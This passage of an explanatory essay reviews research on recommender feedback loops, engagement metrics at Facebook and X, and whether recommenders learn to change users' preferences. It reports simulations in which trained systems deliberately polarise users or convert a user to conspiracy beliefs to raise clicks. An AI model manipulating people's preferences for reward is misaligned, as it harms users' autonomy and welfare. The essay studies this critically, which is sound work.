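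*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests that replies are part of the problem. It studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, comparing the values they said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's ranking favoured ran slightly against them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a repeat study it disappeared for Republicans. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted poorly or not at all. A plausible example is a man who replies to a rant against cycle lanes because he disagrees with it. However, the study had only 961 likes, reposts and replies to analyse,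 and it didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had already tried to replace a poor measure with a better one. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". The company would also stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments, according to Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. By the end of that month it had fallen by roughly 5%, according to Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018).

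Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Facebook's new internal measure gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text or an emoji reaction, including "angry" (Nieman Lab, 2021), and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers for how closely people were connected. Before multipliers, a holiday photograph with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten angry reactions and twenty long, argumentative comments would earn 650.

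Publishers noticed the change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that a post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while its videos and its articles on self-care struggled. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

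The effects on readers were less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that people found posts from close connections more meaningful, but many told Facebook in mid-2018 that their feeds had got worse. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, gives more systematic results. When Facebook compared users with a group that kept the old ranking, the number who were most satisfied was 0.5% higher under the new one. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. These comparisons can't capture every effect, because when a political party turns negative to suit the new ranking, its posts also reach people who still have the old one.

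In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting political and health posts based on the comments and reshares it expected them to gain as they spread. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg declined to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the new engagement measure. Responding for Facebook in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021) said the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to the company. Whatever Facebook's motives, its point system could give as many points for an angry comment as for a kind one.

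### The case that feeds already serve their users

People use these apps voluntarily, and they use them less when companies remove the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which largely chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Time spent is the disputed measure, but several platforms also found that fewer people kept coming back, and that this effect lasted for months or years. Returning is better evidence of what users want than time spent, because in the two-selves model the reflective self opens the app. Even so, returning shows only that a visit has some value to the user. The man in the table above returns whether his welfare is nine or one. A notification may also prompt him to open the app before he has reflected.

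Companies also have commercial reasons to consider more than immediate engagement. When Facebook removed some of its penalties on clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months. Switching to a chronological feed does not reliably reduce low-quality content. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the normal feeds included quality controls.

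Many platforms now ask users directly what they want. Five of the seven at the workshop surveyed users about individual posts and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer, although one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey asking how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Of the videos that Meta's older rules had identified as matching, only 48.3% did so according to users' ratings. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

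How well a survey can correct a recommendation algorithm depends on the question it asks. A man watching videos in bed might truthfully say that clips of cyclists falling into canals match his interests, even if he doesn't think they're worth his time. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions at Meta, using nearly 200,000 responses from 18 countries. Asking how likely people were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predictions about who came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time, which is closer to reflective endorsement, brought no significant improvement. A company that chooses questions by how well they predict return visits would therefore drop the question about whether a video was worth users' time. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value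 to users.

Some recommender engineers think the systems already serve people well. Viewers surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection, and a subscription service earns money when people choose to keep paying, however much they watch. People may also ask for documentaries and then watch crime shows. If a service gave them the documentaries and more of them cancelled, it would be hard to say which preference was the real one. This is a good reason not to treat stated preferences as infallible. But a system can do better than a random selection and still serve people poorly, and some people switch recommendations off because they watch more than they want to.

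Few people use the controls they already have. Workshop participants estimated that at most a few percent of users do, not counting the choice of whom to follow. This could mean that most people are content, but it may also reflect the default settings. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

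## Feedback loops between an algorithm and its users

When a company trains a recommendation algorithm on clicks or survey answers, the algorithm and its users form a feedback loop. The algorithm influences what users see before they respond, so its training data partly reflects its own earlier choices.

Feedback loops overlap with two related ideas, performative prediction and auto-induced distributional shift. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Next year the bank's records contain more defaults, partly because of its own rates. This is auto-induced distributional shift, a term Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined in *Hidden Incentives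 for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. If the bank then retrains its model on those records and charges similar applicants even more, it has a feedback loop.

A bank that never updates its model still makes performative predictions, but they don't feed back into later ones. A feed can also have a loop when its predictions aren't performative. If the man at the bus stop sees mostly bicycle clips, his log fills up with them and the app shows him more, even if the predictions don't change how he reacts to any clip. Some shifts in data have outside causes, such as the first snow for a crash-prediction model trained in summer. Others are auto-induced, and these can be welcome. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision alarm that works so well that it prevents the crashes it predicts. How engineers train a system determines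 whether it gains by causing such shifts.

### Three ways the data can change

A topic's share of views can rise for different reasons. Suppose a video app has 120 users, who each watch ten clips a day. Sixty are cyclists who watch five bicycle clips each, and the other sixty watch one each, so bicycle clips make up 30% of views. A year later they make up 40%. Forty of the non-cyclists may have got bored and left, which would raise the share to 320 of 800 views even if the remaining users hadn't changed. Or everyone may have stayed and watched more bicycle clips because the app offered more. Or the non-cyclists may have come to like bicycle clips, and would now pick more of them even from last year's feed.

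Only the last of these is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants. The company can't distinguish it from the others using the app's totals. To rule out departures, the company would have to follow the same people over the year. It would then have to offer them last year's selection again and see whether they chose differently.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat these as separate loops because each changes a different part of the system. Their example of departing users is speech recognition. If a voice assistant often misunderstands people with foreign accents, some of them stop using it. The company then collects training data mostly from native speakers, and the next version may be even worse at understanding foreign accents. The company may not notice, because it can't count errors for people who have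 left. Their example of changed preferences is a news recommender that shifts readers' political opinions through the articles it selects, though only experiments can establish how often that happens to real readers. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops and concluded that loops can reduce a system's biases as well as reinforce them.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this eventually produces a model that no longer needs to change. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a company deploys that model. A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on one piece of data, z. Each retraining finds the settings with the lowest average loss on data that the previous model helped to produce:

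θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

In the simplest case, the app has one setting, the number of minutes a day it predicts the man will spend on bicycle clips. The higher the prediction, the more of these clips it shows him. Suppose he watches them for 10 minutes a day, plus half a minute for every minute predicted. The company starts with a prediction of zero, and each retraining sets the new prediction to the time he has just spent. The table compares this response with two stronger ones.

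| Minutes watched | Response of 0.5 | Response of 1 | Response of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 retraining | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| After 2 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| After 3 | 18.75 | 40 | 53.7 |
| After 10 | 19.99 | 110 | 321.5 |

With a response of 0.5, the gap between the man's daily viewing and 20 minutes halves with each retraining. Viewing would hold steady at 20 minutes, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a response of 1, viewing rises by ten minutes with each retraining, indefinitely. With a response of 1.2, each increase is larger than the last, and after eighteen retrainings he would be watching for more than 24 hours a day. A real response would have to weaken well before that, so viewing would level off at some ceiling, such as the amount of free time he has.

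For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, which is the one-for-one threshold in the table. If ε is at or above the limit, retraining can fail to converge. The theorem also requires a loss with a single, well-defined low point. The losses used to train large neural networks generally don't have one, so the theorem explains the mechanism but can't guarantee that a real feed will settle.

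Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive models predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A traffic app's forecasts could alternate in a similar way if drivers avoided every road where it forecast a jam. Those roads would then be clear, and the app would forecast no jams there the next day.

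A stable model can look perfectly accurate even when its predictions influence what users do. Once the app predicts 20 minutes and the man watches for 20 minutes, a check of predictions against outcomes finds no error, although he would watch for only 10 if the app predicted none. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows formally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a recommender is only predicting what its users would have done anyway.

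A stable model also doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same reasoning applies to clicks. Suppose the man has a 70% chance of clicking on a bicycle clip when the app's forecast is 50%, and each extra point of forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches his actual click rate. But a forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though he would click only 77% of the time. The higher forecast is less accurate, but it makes his behaviour predictable enough to reduce the total error. Ordinary retraining misses it because it fits the current data without accounting for how a new forecast would change his behaviour.

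This framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. People have memories, so *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues for models that also track each user's internal state. In its small example, watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span, and the next attention span is half the old one plus the quality of the video. A viewer who has seen a long run of videos of quality 1 has an attention span of 2, and watches another such video for 2 units of time. A viewer who has seen a long run of videos of quality 2 has an attention span of 4, and watches that same quality 1 video for 4 units. A company that looked only at the last video would wrongly conclude that the two viewers had different tastes.

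### How early chance can lock in

In a real feed, unlike in the watch-time example, the company learns how the man responds only to the items it shows him. Suppose an app shows him one bicycle clip and one gardening clip. On average, he would finish 50% of bicycle clips and 80% of gardening clips. He finishes the bicycle clip, but his bus arrives during the gardening clip and he closes it. The app now estimates that he finishes 100% of bicycle clips and 0% of gardening clips. If it always shows the topic with the higher estimate, it will show only bicycles from then on. The bicycle estimate will fall towards 50% but stay above gardening's 0%, which can't rise because the app collects no more data on gardening.

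With these odds, one in ten people with the same tastes would finish the bicycle clip and abandon the gardening clip, and would never see gardening again. More bicycle data wouldn't correct the mistake. The same problem affects hiring software that learns only about the people an employer hired, lending software that learns only about applicants who got loans, and predictive policing software that records crime only where police patrol.

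The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items partly to learn about them. If the app gave one slot in twenty to a topic chosen at random, ten of the next 400 clips would be about gardening, on average. The man would finish about eight of them, which would raise the app's estimate for gardening to 8 out of 11, or 73%, and gardening would overtake bicycles. More efficient methods add a bonus to the scores of items that the system has rarely shown, and shrink the bonus as data accumulate.

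Exploration has a less predictable effect if exposure also changes what people want. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind simulated a user whose interest in an item shifts slightly after each reaction to it. For some items, clicks strengthen interest, which leads to more clicks. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds. Those with perfect knowledge of the user narrowed the user's interests fastest, two that explored were slower, and random selection was slowest.

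Exploration usually slowed the narrowing, but it could also speed it up by revealing the items whose appeal grew fastest. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows any one of them. But they use "item" for whole categories as well as single videos, and a video app that receives new uploads every second may still be choosing from mostly the same topics. They also assumed that interest reinforces itself, and say that designers typically don't know how real users' interests change.

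### Simulating months of retraining

Recommenders could also change how varied people's choices are, both for each person and for everyone together, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose three people each listen to four albums, one only to jazz, one only to folk and one only to metal. If recommendations lead the folk and metal fans to replace two albums each with jazz, both of them have more varied listening, but the group's listening becomes less varied, because jazz goes from a third of the total to two thirds.

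In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated online shopping with data from 2,191 Amazon customers. Their software repeatedly recommended products, simulated purchases and retrained the recommender on the results. Individual customers, mainly medium and heavy buyers, bought a wider range of products, while purchases as a whole became concentrated on fewer products.

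Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues revised that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which adds music listening data from Last.fm. They simulated eight kinds of recommender over two years, with monthly retraining. For each choice, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user chose independently from a mix of generally popular items (40%), items from their own past (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%).

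The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when almost all of it goes to one item. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates spread their listening more evenly, and some recommenders had a similar but milder effect on Amazon customers. Collective variety on Amazon fell, however. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% with that recommender increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. Changes on Last.fm were much smaller, and one simple recommender, which suggests items similar to those a user has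 already chosen, drew new listeners to obscure artists.

When Barlacchi and colleagues instead held the adoption rate constant and followed users from month to month, individual variety fell steadily with every recommender and in both datasets. People who relied heavily on recommendations could finish with more variety than people who didn't, but with less than they had started with. Comparing the two groups only at the end would not reveal this decline.

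That decline is hard to attribute to the recommenders alone, since it followed a similar course whatever the adoption rate. When simulated users chose without a recommender, many of their options were their own past purchases, which could make their choices repetitive. One limitation of the measure is that it captures how evenly someone spreads attention over the items in their history, so a listener who divides time equally between two artists scores as more varied than one who has a favourite among fifty. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute one apparent gain in variety on Last.fm to people redistributing their time among familiar artists.

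### What a simulation can't establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, and that changing the recommender's design would alter the effect if users behaved as the researchers assumed. It can't show whether real users behave that way or how large the effect is on a real platform.

What a model predicts about a feedback loop can depend on how it assumes users behave. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people whose opinions move towards whatever they click on. Passive users always click with the same probability, and their opinions drift. Reactive users click less often whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If the recommendations and their friends' views are far enough from their original opinions, they eventually stop clicking, and the recommender can then affect them only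 through friends who keep clicking. Both kinds of user are plausible, and the mathematics can't determine how common each is.

Simulations also leave out some ways that data can change. Barlacchi and colleagues used real records to set how many items each person bought or played each day, so their simulated users could change what they chose but couldn't lose interest and leave. Dean and colleagues point out that most simulators also treat the available content as fixed. Real creators adapt, like the Polish party that posted more negative material after Facebook changed its ranking. Checking a simulation against past data is of limited use, because those data come from people who were already using some recommender.

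### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

Experiments on live platforms study real users rather than simulated ones. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users ran for about a week in spring 2022. The company had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the app offers a typical user each day.

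The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75% and total use rose by 2.18%, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who used the app for the typical 1.8 hours. After the boost ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". They think the app had been showing some people less celebrity entertainment than they would have watched, and had little data to correct the mistake because it rarely showed them any. This is the gardening problem on a large scale. The reminders produced new data, the recommender updated its estimates, and the later feeds held people's attention better.

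Several results fit this account. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the feed rose by 3.9% and the share of anime by 2.5%, while videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Use of live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't select, did not change. If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, their use of live streams should have risen too.

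Other results fit less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, far less than gaming. Luo and colleagues expected it to rise most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the whole effect came through the extra people who received one, one video of under thirty seconds raised their night-time use by 93%, which is a large increase to attribute to it.

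The company randomised who got the boost but not whether the recommender could learn from the responses, so the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use and weaker evidence about why. A direct test would boost the reminders for two groups and exclude one group's responses from training. If the increase persisted only in the group whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause. Both groups in the actual experiment shared a recommender, so some of what it learned from the boosted users may also have affected what it showed the comparison group. In that case, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

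Luo and colleagues describe the later feeds as a better match for tastes people already had. But the viewing records would look the same if people had only come to like such videos that week. The researchers had no survey data on what users wanted before or after the campaign, or on whether they were glad to be awake.

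## Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users

The company that ran the sleep reminders wanted less night-time use, so the extra viewing was an accident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that recommenders also change their users for a more systematic reason, which is that it pays. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks. One might expect such an algorithm to look for items that each user likes. Russell writes that the solution is instead "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. His argument has four premises:

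1. The system maximises clicks over time.
2. Some users are easier to predict than others, and the system gets more clicks from them.
3. Recommendations can move users towards predictability.
4. Training rewards the system for moving them.

If all four are true, a capable enough system will learn to change its users even if no one asked it to. Russell's main example is politics. He thinks people with extreme views click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The claim about fascism concerns what feeds have already done, so it needs much more evidence than a claim about what they could do.

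### Clicks, predictability and noise

The first premise fits some recommenders better than others, because maximising the chance of a click on the next item is a different objective from maximising clicks over a year. X's ranking model predicts what a user will do with one post, so a change in the user's tastes next month does not improve that prediction. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a Spotify recommender with a longer horizon, which chose items by the listening they would lead to over 60 days. Median listening over that period was more than 80% higher than in the control group. The system achieved this by recommending largely different items, using estimates of how much people keep listening to something once they start. Optimising for the long term can therefore increase listening by finding things people will stay with, even if nobody's tastes change.

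The second premise needs a small correction, because the app benefits from a strong taste that it knows about, rather than from predictability alone. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but the app gains nothing from him. If a man clicks on 90% of bicycle clips and 10% of gardening clips, the app can get 90 clicks by showing him 100 bicycle clips. If he clicks on half of each, it can get only 50 from 100 clips. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them.

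Evidence that people's views can change is easy to find. Franklin (2022) cites an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered the answers participants had given about their preferences. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. But the third premise also requires the system to change people's views in a direction that produces more clicks.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that any system was doing it yet. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so noise and the larger gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any gain from doing so. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If YouTube introduces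 the man to a channel about bicycle repair, he may click on every video it posts, but perhaps he always wanted such videos and just hadn't found the channel.

Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose an app shows the man 20 clips a day and he clicks on 12. The app could use one slot a day for clips that slowly strengthen his taste for cycling. He clicks on these only 20% of the time instead of 60%, so the app loses 0.4 clicks a day, or 12 over a month. If the clips raise his click rate on everything else from 60% to 61% after that, the app gains 0.2 clicks a day and takes 60 days to make up the loss. His daily total varies by about two clicks through chance, ten times the gain, so a system using only his log would need more than a year to detect the improvement.

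However, recommenders learn from millions of people at once, which weakens the point about noise. In a comparison with a million users in each group, chance would typically separate the two daily averages by about 0.003 clicks, so a gain of 0.2 would be obvious. It would be harder to work out which of the 600 clips each person saw that month had caused the gain. The point about present tastes is stronger. If Luo and colleagues are right about why the sleep reminders increased viewing, even a very large app had a lot to gain from matching people's existing interests. Training would probably find those gains first, because they appear sooner.

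### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Freitas-Groff doubts that systems act on the incentive to change users, but the incentive could still exist. Krueger and colleagues, who coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift", distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

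Suppose cyclists click more than gardeners. A recommender scored on clicks then has an incentive to get gardeners interested in cycling. If engineers score the model only on the next clip, its training should not connect today's cycling clip with next month's clicks, so the incentive stays hidden. Scoring it on a whole month of clicks reveals the incentive, but the model may still not act on it, either because the data are too noisy or because matching clips to users' existing interests brings in more clicks than changing those interests.

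Engineers can also reveal an incentive by accident, without changing what they measure. To show this, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests, which they call "unit tests" after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A prediction problem with a loophole

The first unit test uses supervised learning, in which a learner makes predictions and training corrects them against the right answers. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any information to go on:

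y₁ ~ N(0, s × σ²)

y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

N(0, v) is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance v, and s is a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each number is 0. The loophole is that s becomes 0 at the next step if the learner's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. When s is 0, y₁ has no variance, so it is always 0 and predicting 0 is always right.

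The table gives the average total squared error when σ² is 1 and s starts at 1.

| Step | Learner predicts 0 and 0 | Learner predicts 0 and just over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.25 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4.75** |

The second learner does worse on y₂ at every step because its prediction is off-centre by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. From the second step on, it more than makes up for this because it has made y₁ easy to predict. Its advantage comes from changing what it predicts, much as a recommender might benefit from changing a user.

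Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to lower the current error, which for y₂ always means moving it towards 0, and does not account for the reduction in error at the next step.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. The method ranked learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. A learner whose second prediction had drifted above 0.5 had a lower loss by then, so the method tended to copy it. A large population is more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals give more opportunities to copy it. In large populations, learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same as before.

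The second unit test uses reinforcement learning. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. With population-based training, it often cooperated instead.

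This happened even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time and is now getting the benefit. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, failed in 10 of 30 runs without any population-based training, but only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to make failure possible. Engineers therefore can't assume that a system will ignore the future just because they set it to count only the present.

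As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes y₁ easy, the next learner benefits, so the first gains no advantage in the selection. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to almost the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

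Context swapping did not work in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its subject, and users who liked what they saw came back more. Krueger and colleagues built these effects in, so the experiment tests only whether population-based training makes them larger. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster, usually until a single type dominated. But when the researchers compared systems at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, and less change below it. Swapping had little effect on any of these results. Each copy of the environment developed its own audience, so what a learner had learned in one copy could be wrong in the next.

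### Simulated feeds that change simulated people

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that, unlike Krueger and colleagues', has a long-term goal of its own. It starts from a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects a user's interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. A system that maximises long-term reward may therefore learn to change users' interests, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering.

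In one model, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Each right-wing post makes this user more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views can harden people's politics. Showing only left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit, showing those first and then 22 left-wing posts would earn an average of 17.3 clicks, 0.8 from the right-wing posts and 16.5 from the left-wing ones.

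The recommender, trained with Q-learning, found a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to infer which side the user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side in the second quarter, and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users, but it matched the tastes of centrists, whom it couldn't polarise. It also used the strategy on kinds of user that were absent from its training.

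A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of the posts and then sticking with whichever source had done best, though its random choices would have polarised some users by chance. Deliberate tampering therefore brought little extra reward, even in a simulation designed to make it possible, yet the trained recommender learned to tamper every time. One reason is that Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. The versions that large platforms use have no such guarantee, and such a small advantage might never show up in their much noisier data.

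Kasirzadeh and Evans also offer a precise test of whether a recommender exploits tampering. The test compares the recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect users' preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real one is exploiting tampering. Suppose extreme political clips get the most clicks today. A model that optimizes only for the next click would show them in both worlds, so by this definition it isn't exploiting tampering, even if the clips make people more extreme. Extreme content in a feed therefore doesn't establish Russell's explanation for it.

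A company can't train its recommender in a world where recommendations have no effect on users, but it could try to predict the effects before launch. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on logs of past behaviour to estimate how users' preferences would develop under a recommender nobody had used yet. They compared these estimated preferences with the users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed under a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. They then trained some recommenders to do well by all three sets of preferences, which penalises changing users to raise engagement.

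The table shows how much value simulated users got from the items they chose, judged by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

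Long-term training raised engagement (first column) by 31% over the one-step recommender, but users got nothing of value by the standard of their initial preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender largely corrected the problem but reduced its engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting engagement as "slightly lower", but Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in viewing time as significant, so a company is unlikely to accept a 30% loss voluntarily.

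These figures rely on perfect knowledge of the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the scores with their trained model instead, the penalised long-term recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised one's estimated total score was 8.91, compared with a true score of 6.33, so a company using the method would underestimate the problem. The researchers also chose the setting so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

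### Why a shorter horizon is only a partial fix

A later theoretical paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), explains when changing a user becomes the best strategy. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob would rate being left alone at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. But one exposure makes him a believer, and from then on he rates each further exposure at 100. Over two steps, exposing him both times scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him every time scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. A system that maximises Bob's total ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him, against his original wishes.

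Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the user's average long-run reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, then changing the user is the best strategy over a long enough period. This supports Russell's reasoning in principle, but it doesn't resolve the objection that real training may never find that strategy.

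Limiting the system to looking one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would strengthen the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces users' trust in the platform later, so a one-step system always chooses it, while a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight goals that designers might give a system whose users can change. Each goal could either encourage unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. For example, a system that evaluates every outcome by a user's initial preferences may act to keep the user from ever changing their mind.

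### Whether A/B tests can select for changing users

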